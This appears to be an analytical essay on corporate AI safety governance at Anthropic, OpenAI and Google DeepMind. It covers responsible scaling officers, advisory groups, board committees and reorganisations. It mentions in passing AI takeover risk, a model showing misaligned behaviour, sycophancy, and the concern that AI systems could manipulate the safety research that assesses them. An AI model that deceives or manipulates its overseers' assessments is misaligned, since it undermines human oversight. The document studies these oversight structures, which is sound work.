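This work uses computer chips and engineers that other teams want. Correcting a reward may mean another training run, and each run needs thousands of test conversations afterwards. Monitoring adds a continuing expense. A head of alignment who has no say in how the company divides its computing power may write an excellent document that has little effect on the model. This seems to me the best practical argument for giving the safety lead a senior research post.

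### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues for this kind of work even though it frightens him. Carlsmith is a philosopher who led a research team at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the risk of AI systems seizing power. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He nevertheless joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's constitution, which he works on there according to Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*.

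Carlsmith considers the objection that the document may be the wrong thing to work on. On this argument, most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from models that disobey their instructions. Anyone can write "do not take over the world", but getting a model to comply is difficult. Another version of the objection accepts that good instructions are also hard to write, but holds that developers will fail at getting models to obey first. Carlsmith gives both versions some weight and is more sympathetic to the first.

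Carlsmith still thinks the document matters, partly because a model could cause a catastrophe while following it. A very capable system might satisfy the wording of a goal in a way its authors would hate. There is also a large grey area between obedience and open defiance, which might affect whether a model tries to take power. The document's content could also make obedience easier or harder to train, and he expects it to affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. I find the point about training the most persuasive, since the sycophancy example shows that writing a rule and getting a model to follow it are hard to separate.

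The essay is also about whether to work for a frontier developer at all. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier company can set good practice for testing dangerous models, share credible evidence of danger and support suitable regulation, but its existence may also intensify the race between developers. He doesn't think whether Anthropic does net good settles his own decision, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall.

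Some of Carlsmith's critics would rather restrain AI development, and they argue that people should press for this from outside the companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but replies that many proposals for it are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem.

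He also worries that the job will affect his judgement, because his colleagues will share certain assumptions and company shares would give him a reason to avoid conclusions that hurt the business. When readers pressed him about the shares, he said he would accept them for now and might give them up later. He wanted the money partly to donate, but also for his own security and freedom and to help his family. He was unsure whether safety staff in general should be denied shares, since the lower pay might push good researchers into work on capabilities.

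Before joining, Carlsmith also settled what he could publish. He needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He said that if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith wrote the essay before his first day, so it contains his reasons for taking the job but no evidence of how much influence he has had since. It is also a better argument for taking a technical job than for making such jobs the centre of a company's safety arrangements. Carlsmith thinks no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and an employee who believes that may want a way to stop the work as well as a chance to improve it.

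### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has organised its safety work in several ways since 2023, which allows a rough test of the research view. In December 2023, its Safety Systems team was responsible for preventing misuse of existing models, and its Superalignment team worked on future models far more capable than people, according to the Russian news report *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* in Kommersant. The company had also announced a Preparedness team that year, led by Aleksander Madry.

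OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*.

Superalignment was a research team that OpenAI's chief scientist helped run, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Few safety teams have been better placed to influence research, so separation from OpenAI's main work doesn't easily explain why the company would have ignored it. If the team still lost out to products, giving a safety lead a senior research title does not guarantee success.

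A Lawfare article argued that such departures are themselves a warning, because people who take AI risk very seriously would leave one of the best places to work on it only if OpenAI had clearly stopped supporting their work. This overstates the case, since people leave jobs for many reasons. Leike also kept his influence over research by moving to alignment work at Anthropic. But he was far from the only one to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 people remained of some 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He described people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated more on products. This is one former employee's count, though he was in a good position to make it.

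Two other teams had less to do with launches. The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. It broke up in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Fortune (2024) reported that its economic research went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. The month before, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, though the technology site Gizmodo took it for the successor to Superalignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". Closing these teams may have deprived OpenAI of useful advice, but it is little evidence about who should run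 the training and testing of models.

The preparedness post is more relevant, and it has been unstable. According to Mint, other researchers in the department left soon after Madry moved to AI reasoning in 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela later held the job and gave it up in 2025. OpenAI advertised it that December, and on 4 February 2026 Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic's technical staff. Scandinaro had been a product manager at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic. Altman said he would "sleep better tonight" and planned to work with Scandinaro on changes across the company.

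Five months later OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese. Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research lead. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that same week and acknowledged that the model showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and so did Achiam.

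The Financial Times reported that OpenAI then disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself all reported to Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in different subjects now share the work. Scandinaro has moved to a narrower job studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

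More safety staff left over the summer. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. It also cites a Wired report that the alignment teams were undergoing a "messy reorganization". Some of this may have been unrelated to safety. OpenAI was preparing to go public, its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer were also leaving, and one of Axios's sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of weak leaders.

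Even so, this much turnover is a serious problem for the view that safety leads should run research. An officer who works from a checklist can hand it to a successor, but a research leader's influence depends much more on knowing the models, having methods that work and being able to persuade engineers, all of which take time. Five months as head of preparedness is barely enough to see one or two models through to release.

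There isn't yet much evidence on whether the merger improved safety. In August OpenAI paused some training and restricted internal work on GPT-6 Astra, so the new structure didn't prevent the company from slowing down. But OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision, according to The Next Web, and the July break-in at Hugging Face gave the company a strong reason to be careful under any structure. In September an OpenAI representative attributed the year's incidents to inadequate measures for detecting misalignment and to faster progress than expected, Kommersant reported. A supporter of the research view would give the same diagnosis, but it also means OpenAI's safety research hadn't kept up. Robinson, who resigned in the autumn, wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it moved from launch to launch.

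### Who judges the research

Critics object that the merger has a research executive judging work on which that executive's own success depends. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article published after the merger, the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Both have good reason to want OpenAI's models to be safe, but they also have reason to want them finished, and a poor safety result can delay a model that their researchers have spent months building.

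A less obvious conflict concerns methods. Someone who has designed a way to train sycophancy out of a model will naturally test for the kinds of flattery they thought of. The model may pass because the training worked, or because the test resembles the training. This can happen to honest people, and promising to put safety first does not correct it.

Supporters of the merger can answer that OpenAI has already tried separate teams and ignored them. The Next Web argues along these lines that a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", while specialists working beside the engineers can get problems fixed. It also gives the best reply, that after the split no single team sees all the risks. A cyber specialist and a biology specialist might each find a model tolerable, and neither would be responsible for assessing the combined risk. Jain could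 do that, since both apparently report to her, but she works under Glaese.

The history of ignored safety teams supports the merger less than it seems to. If OpenAI's leaders overlooked safety staff because they cared more about products, moving those staff into research won't change those priorities. The move might help if safety staff learned of problems too late or couldn't fix them.

I think the research view is largely right about how models become safer, but much less convincing about who should approve their release. A company can give those jobs to different people. Glaese's teams could design the training and most of the tests, while people outside her chain of command kept some final tests secret and reported the results directly to the company's leaders. OpenAI already has its Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence, but the group's advice will be only as independent as the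 tests and the people behind it. A safety lead inside research might have written the missing sycophancy test months before the April 2025 launch. If the model had failed it, someone would still have needed the authority to hold back an update that users liked.

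## The view that a safety officer should have to approve each decision

When a safety lead can only advise, a launch goes ahead unless an executive acts on the advice. Supporters of sign-off want to reverse that default by requiring a named person to approve each step. If that person were still waiting for a test result, the company would have to wait too.

The rule could matter even if the officer never refuses anything. Suppose a product team finds a fault in a model. Fixing it now would take two weeks, while a refusal at the final review would delay the launch by eight. On average, the team saves time by fixing it now if the chance of a refusal is more than one in four. If the officer only advises, and executives overrule most warnings, the chance is probably lower than that, so the team has a reason to submit the model without fixing it. An unused veto can therefore change a model, which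 also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strong the veto is.

Requiring approval also makes an identifiable person responsible for each decision. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of its staff had doubts about releasing GPT-6 Astra, but an officer who has approved a model can't claim afterwards to have only given advice. That responsibility could make the officer too cautious, because people will blame the officer much more for a disaster than for a delay. Delays can also do harm, for example by keeping a useful security tool from people who defend hospital computers.

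The main example of such a post is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer (RSO).

### The officer's six duties

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists six duties for the RSO and allows for others.

The RSO's duty closest to the sign-off view is to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The policy doesn't define "relevant". The release of a new flagship model almost certainly counts, but a modest update to an old one might not. The RSO probably settles such questions, because the RSO also makes judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies. This gives the RSO considerable power, since the policy relies on phrases that are open to interpretation, such as "strong argument" and "significantly more capable".

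The RSO also oversees the policy's implementation, including whether the work has enough resources. This is relevant to the problem of a head of alignment who can't get enough computing power. The policy doesn't give the RSO a budget, but an officer who controls approvals can presumably tell the chief executive that the next approval will be hard to get until the monitoring team has more engineers.

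Reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, matters because a contract can settle a safety question months in advance. If Anthropic had promised a cloud provider a model by 1 March, refusing approval in late February could put the company in breach. An RSO who saw the draft contract could ask for a clause making delivery conditional on approval.

The RSO's remaining duties are to propose changes to the policy and handle reports of possible breaches. One person therefore helps write the rules, interprets and applies them, and investigates breaches. Anthropic limits this power somewhat by letting staff take complaints to someone other than the RSO, giving the board quarterly updates on complaints, and requiring the board to approve policy changes. The role is also a lot of work for someone with another executive job, as Jared Kaplan had when Anthropic announced his appointment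 as RSO in 2024.

### From draft to approval

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft each risk report. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight main claims. One is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that if a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic's protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

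Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that a model has the fault and the protections would fail is then 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the chance is 2%, five times as high, though the wording hasn't changed. An officer who approves the report has to decide which figure is nearer the truth and whether that risk is acceptable.

The drafters then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and can revise the report in response. They usually consult trusted outsiders as well. In the August report, Claude also reviews the misalignment assessment. That may be a good way to catch errors, but it offers little reassurance about Claude itself. Anthropic recommends very demanding standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because those systems might manipulate the research.

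The report then goes to the chief executive and the RSO, together with the internal criticism and any outside comments. Requiring the criticism and comments to be included is sensible, since a polished report can make a serious objection look minor. The two officers decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the deployment or development plans that depend on it can go ahead.

After approving a report, they must promptly send it, along with their decisions and the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management that can appoint some of the directors. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can check what the RSO has approved. Until version 3.4, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some information relevant to the risks had become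 too sensitive to share so widely.

This process resembles approving each decision less than it first appears to. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, regardless of when it launches models, and the reports mostly cover models already in use. If it starts using a risky model internally between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed.

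Sign-off on a single model therefore depends on the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions. The August report describes a review before internal deployment, but the policy doesn't set out steps for approving a single model, although it does for a risk report. Anthropic's compliance framework, a separate document for meeting its legal obligations, doesn't appear to fill the gap. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the RSO's approval of internal use rests on a policy that Anthropic adopted voluntarily and can change.

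### When the argument depends on rivals

The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve a risk report, in addition to the chief executive and RSO, if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is what a model adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models that could help someone make a weapon. If one company withdraws its model, the danger barely changes, because that person can use one of the others. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its marginal risk is close to zero, and all five models stay on the market.

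The argument can be correct for every company and still leave the public in serious danger. It is also convenient for anyone who wants to launch a product, so requiring approval from people who don't run the business day to day makes good sense. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe any benefits of continuing. It must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

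The exception has a weakness, because the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a "major" part. The RSO's duty to interpret the policy suggests that the RSO would have a large say, so one of the two people whose authority the exception limits may help decide whether it applies. If a report gave three reasons for going ahead and the weakest concerned rivals, the chief executive and RSO could reasonably approve it alone. But they could also present a report that way to avoid a difficult board meeting.

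### Disagreement and dismissal

Anthropic's policy gives the final decision to "the CEO and RSO", which most naturally means that both must agree, though the policy doesn't state this explicitly. On that reading, if the RSO refuses, the report isn't approved and the plans that depend on it should wait. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, no deadline for resolving it and no appeal to the board.

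A safety officer's refusal might stop a planned release, but most of the models in a risk report are already in use, and withholding approval wouldn't automatically withdraw them. The company would just have no approved report. Because Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report at least every six months, it would eventually have to settle the dispute or break its own policy.

The duty to inform the board begins only after approval. If an RSO objected for a week and then gave in, the chief executive and RSO would have to send the board the report and the internal feedback, but the policy doesn't require them to mention their disagreement. An RSO with serious doubts would be wise to record them in the internal feedback, which the board and LTBT must receive.

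Anthropic also does not specify who appoints the RSO, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. A veto is much weaker if the chief executive can immediately replace an officer who uses it. Kaplan has some protection as a co-founder whose departure would attract attention, but he presumably also has a large financial stake in the company's success. A successor from outside might have a smaller stake but also far less standing. Requiring the board to approve the RSO's dismissal would help, though how much would depend on how willing the board was to oppose the chief executive.

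Even two approvers who are free to disagree may make the same mistake, because they read the same report by the same specialists. At Anthropic, both approvers also helped found the company. If a test has failed to detect a dangerous ability, adding a second approver won't reveal it.

### The staff, the Roadmap and the reviews

The RSO can't run all this alone. In 2024 Anthropic was hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate day-to-day implementation, according to *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, as GovAI notes. Sam McCandlish, who was RSO before Kaplan, also has a large part in the company's safety work. In a statement of 5 November, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that he led much of it, though he didn't claim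 to be the RSO, and that Anthropic would soon report on where it stood against the policy.

Since version 3.0, these staff have also had to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic promises to report whether it has met the goals, but doesn't promise to meet them. The published goals are meant to help safety staff get time and cooperation from colleagues who have commercial deadlines. All full-time employees, the board and the LTBT receive the Roadmap, and the public gets a redacted version.

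In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set out to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for breaking its protections. The goal covered the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties run between April and September.

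Finishing almost three months early could mean the researchers did very well or the target was too easy. Outsiders can at least read the original target, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. But Anthropic judged its own result. GovAI suggests the company could also have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. An RSO could check such a commitment more easily than a general duty to provide "sufficient resources".

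The goals change as staff complete them. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched several ambitious security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects. The Roadmap of 19 October added a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic thinks rules about releasing individual models may need to be combined with measures on how quickly research advances. Such measures would be useful because an officer might approve ten releases that are each reasonable but together leave too little time to learn from mistakes.

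Anthropic regularly reviews its own compliance with the policy and promises to commission an outside review about once a year. The outside review covers only procedure, so a reviewer can confirm that the chief executive and RSO approved a risk report but isn't asked to judge whether they should have approved it.

These reviews can find lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic published four from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced a specified test of autonomy without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Others weren't designed to show that a model was below the danger level by the safety margin Anthropic had set, a factor of six in scale.

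Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than a minimal safety risk, and a three-day delay does seem minor. In response to three of the four, it changed or clarified the policy, including by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had a sensible reason for the longer interval, since hurried tests can miss dangerous abilities. But an organisation that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has learned something or merely made compliance easier.

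### How the policy changes

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It issued five versions in less than five months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
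|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Drops the general commitment to pause; introduces risk reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the automated research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may pause when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the LTBT request outside reviews of risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
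| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the automated research threshold again; restricts access to fully unredacted risk reports |

Much of the drafting is working out what a definition means in awkward cases. In version 3.0, a model crossed the automated research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean gains in what AI systems can do or in researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic meant gains in what the systems can do.

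In the policy's worked example, developers use three times as much computing power over a year and their methods become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. Making two such years' progress in one year would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

In version 3.4, Anthropic settled a harder case, in which AI tools would double the pace of progress but a shortage of chips halves it, so progress looks normal. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the current trend might continue. That is a reasonable way to define a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it means the company could rely heavily on automated research without crossing the threshold, and progress could then speed up sharply when the shortage ended.

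The May change to the weapons threshold was just as important. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the threshold has covered models that can replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise need, where the potential damage is comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold now includes smaller catastrophes but requires a more capable model, so an RSO might reach a different conclusion about the same model in June than in April.

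### What the officer enforces after version 3.0

The biggest change to the RSO's job came in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version with the commitment to pause, an RSO could compare the protections in place with those the policy required. If the protections fell short, the RSO could refuse approval and cite that commitment.

That promise had an exception from the start. GovAI recounts that the original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still understood the commitment to pause as binding, and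 GovAI thinks Anthropic failed to correct them.

Version 3.0 removed the general commitment, mainly because Anthropic thought that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Kaplan defending the change to Time magazine by saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His defence is awkward for the sign-off view because he was the officer responsible for enforcing the old promise, though he may well have argued for dropping it because he thought that would make the world safer.

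Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to recognise danger. If crossing a threshold meant expensive security work or a pause, staff would be under pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed it. They might find it easier to be honest about what the model could do if the consequences were less severe. This is a serious argument, and it applies to any officer with a veto, because people will try harder to avoid giving the officer grounds for a refusal when the consequences of a refusal are greater.

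Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the new version at first. They expected it to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a report would cause far less alarm than breaking a promise to pause. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

They became more positive about the policy change after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and using the escape clause instead would have given the company a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought openly changing the policy was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep, especially since existing protections remained and the new risk reports covered some internal models. But they noted that Anthropic still set its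 own goals and judged its own progress. They suggested requiring board approval before the company deployed models above a certain level of capability.

The critic thezvi is less forgiving in two posts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he counts the vetoes held by executives, the board and the LTBT among the most important parts of the policy, but points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. In the companion post, he welcomes Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change beforehand but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

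The RSO still has to sign off, but now has to decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans should go ahead, in a report that must weigh risks against benefits. This allows more caution in one respect, because an RSO can object to a danger that no existing threshold covers. But to stop something, the RSO usually has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits, whereas previously it might have been enough to show that a required protection was missing.

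Some firm commitments to delay remain for highly capable models, those that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs. Both conditions require knowledge of other companies' secret work, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether they apply. The people who interpret the policy therefore have another large judgement to make.

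On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. The two approvers had signed the report months before METR published this criticism. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and LTBT consider a report.

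Five days later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for a doubling of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing's explanation that the decision relied on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

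The announcement gives some support to the argument about incentives, since Anthropic recognised a major threshold once doing so no longer implied a pause. But the company's research was also moving faster by then, and one preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such developments.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, systematic alignment assessments, stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. It doesn't automatically stop training or release. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it did with general releases on 30 November. But if the RSO had wanted to halt a training run the day after the filing, and neither of the commitments about competitors applied, the threshold alone would not have required Anthropic to halt it.

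## The view that safety leads advise, executives decide and boards oversee

No safety lead at OpenAI has approval rights like those of Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, so OpenAI's safety leads have less formal power. But there are reasons to prefer an advisory role even for a company that wants strong safety staff.

### Why a safety lead might only advise

The chief executive answers for everything the company does, including dangers outside a given adviser's field. Suppose a biologist on the safety staff wants two more months to test a new model. Customers would keep using the old model in the meantime, and it may be easier to jailbreak, as GPT-6 Astra's predecessor was. Someone has to weigh that risk against the value of the extra tests. The chief executive can also move engineers onto the problem, which an officer with only a veto can't do.

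Advisers may also be more honest about danger when someone else makes the decision. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its general commitment to pause. Someone who only advises can put a risk at 10% and leave the chief executive to decide whether that is too high. The drawback is that an adviser who faces no consequences for a false alarm may raise one whenever in doubt, and executives who have heard many false alarms will probably ignore the next warning.

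Executives can misjudge a risk or want a launch too much, so under this view a board must also be able to overrule them. Directors have no product deadlines to meet, and they can dismiss a chief executive. But most of them have other jobs, and they know little about a model beyond what the company tells them.

### The Safety Advisory Group, step by step

The rules for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework by August 2026, so these rules may soon change.

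Under the framework, OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which can be renewed. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate. Short terms bring in new opinions, but they also let whoever makes the appointments drop a difficult member by not reappointing them.

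The SAG approves the threat models before there is a model to judge. When staff can't tell whether the framework covers a model, the SAG also decides that. This decision matters because models outside the framework never reach the group. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. It can also cover an old model if OpenAI changes the terms of access, for example by letting customers retrain it.

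For a covered model, the SAG first reads the Capabilities Report. It may find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or find that it hasn't and recommend nothing more. If the evidence is insufficient, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by outside experts. It can also ask independent specialists to assess the evidence.

The Safeguards Report has to list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one with protections and estimate the remaining risk. The SAG compares these findings with what other companies' models already allow people to do. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The framework tells the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable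 when two remedies would work equally well, but it could discourage members from recommending a long delay.

The leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, the SAG cannot "filibuster". There is a good reason for this clause, since a committee that could delay a launch by never reaching a conclusion would have an unintended veto. But as written, the clause also lets the leadership decide without the group's involvement when the group isn't stalling.

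Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. They could therefore find out if the chief executive went against the recommendation, which outsiders usually can't.

### What the board's committee can reverse

Above the leadership is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under the framework, it has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from the leadership. The full board may then reverse a decision or order a different one. The committee gets its information from the leadership, whose decisions it is reviewing, and the framework doesn't mention a separate way for the SAG's chair to report to the committee.

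The committee originally had less power. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. A news article from that month, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, quotes OpenAI's promise that the committee and the full board would have authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to Quartz, the committee could approve the risk assessments behind launch decisions.

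OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee's position. The company wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent about a year reviewing the plan and obtained several commitments in return for not opposing it.

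Delaware's terms made OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a committee of the Foundation's board, with authority over the whole group. It can demand further protections, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and the Foundation had a year to find at least one more director who was not on both boards.

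The power to act below a threshold matters because harm that falls short of the threshold can still be serious. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with California and European Union law, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that might help someone kill 200 people could therefore pass under the first document and still be a serious problem under the second. The SSC can intervene without first deciding which definition is better.

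California's memorandum requires OpenAI to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Fortune (2025) reported that the memorandum also gives the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to the information that board gets about safety decisions. Kolter is the only person the memorandum names apart from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

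Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he joined OpenAI's board in 2024, the company noted that his research includes ways of testing how robust AI models are. He told reporters that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. It could ask OpenAI to delay a model until particular protections were in place, he said, but he wouldn't reveal whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. He also said the committee's remit ranged from agents that leak data to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health.

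The other members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Fortune still counted three members besides Kolter in November 2025. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined them in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer at the company. This matters because a director who sits only on the Foundation's board helps to meet Delaware's condition, which fell due the following month.

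Christiano kept his post as an adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he recused himself from all its work involving OpenAI and from all its model evaluations. His joining OpenAI's committee gave it a second member who can read a technical report critically, but reduced the help he can give the government with the same kind of work.

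### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. The company said in April 2025 that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior executive for responsibility, chaired the council. A separate AGI Safety Council, under the co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends protections.

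The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company must review a safety case before releasing the model. For some levels of automated AI research, it must also do so before large-scale internal use. The previous version named both councils among the bodies that could approve the company's response to such a model.

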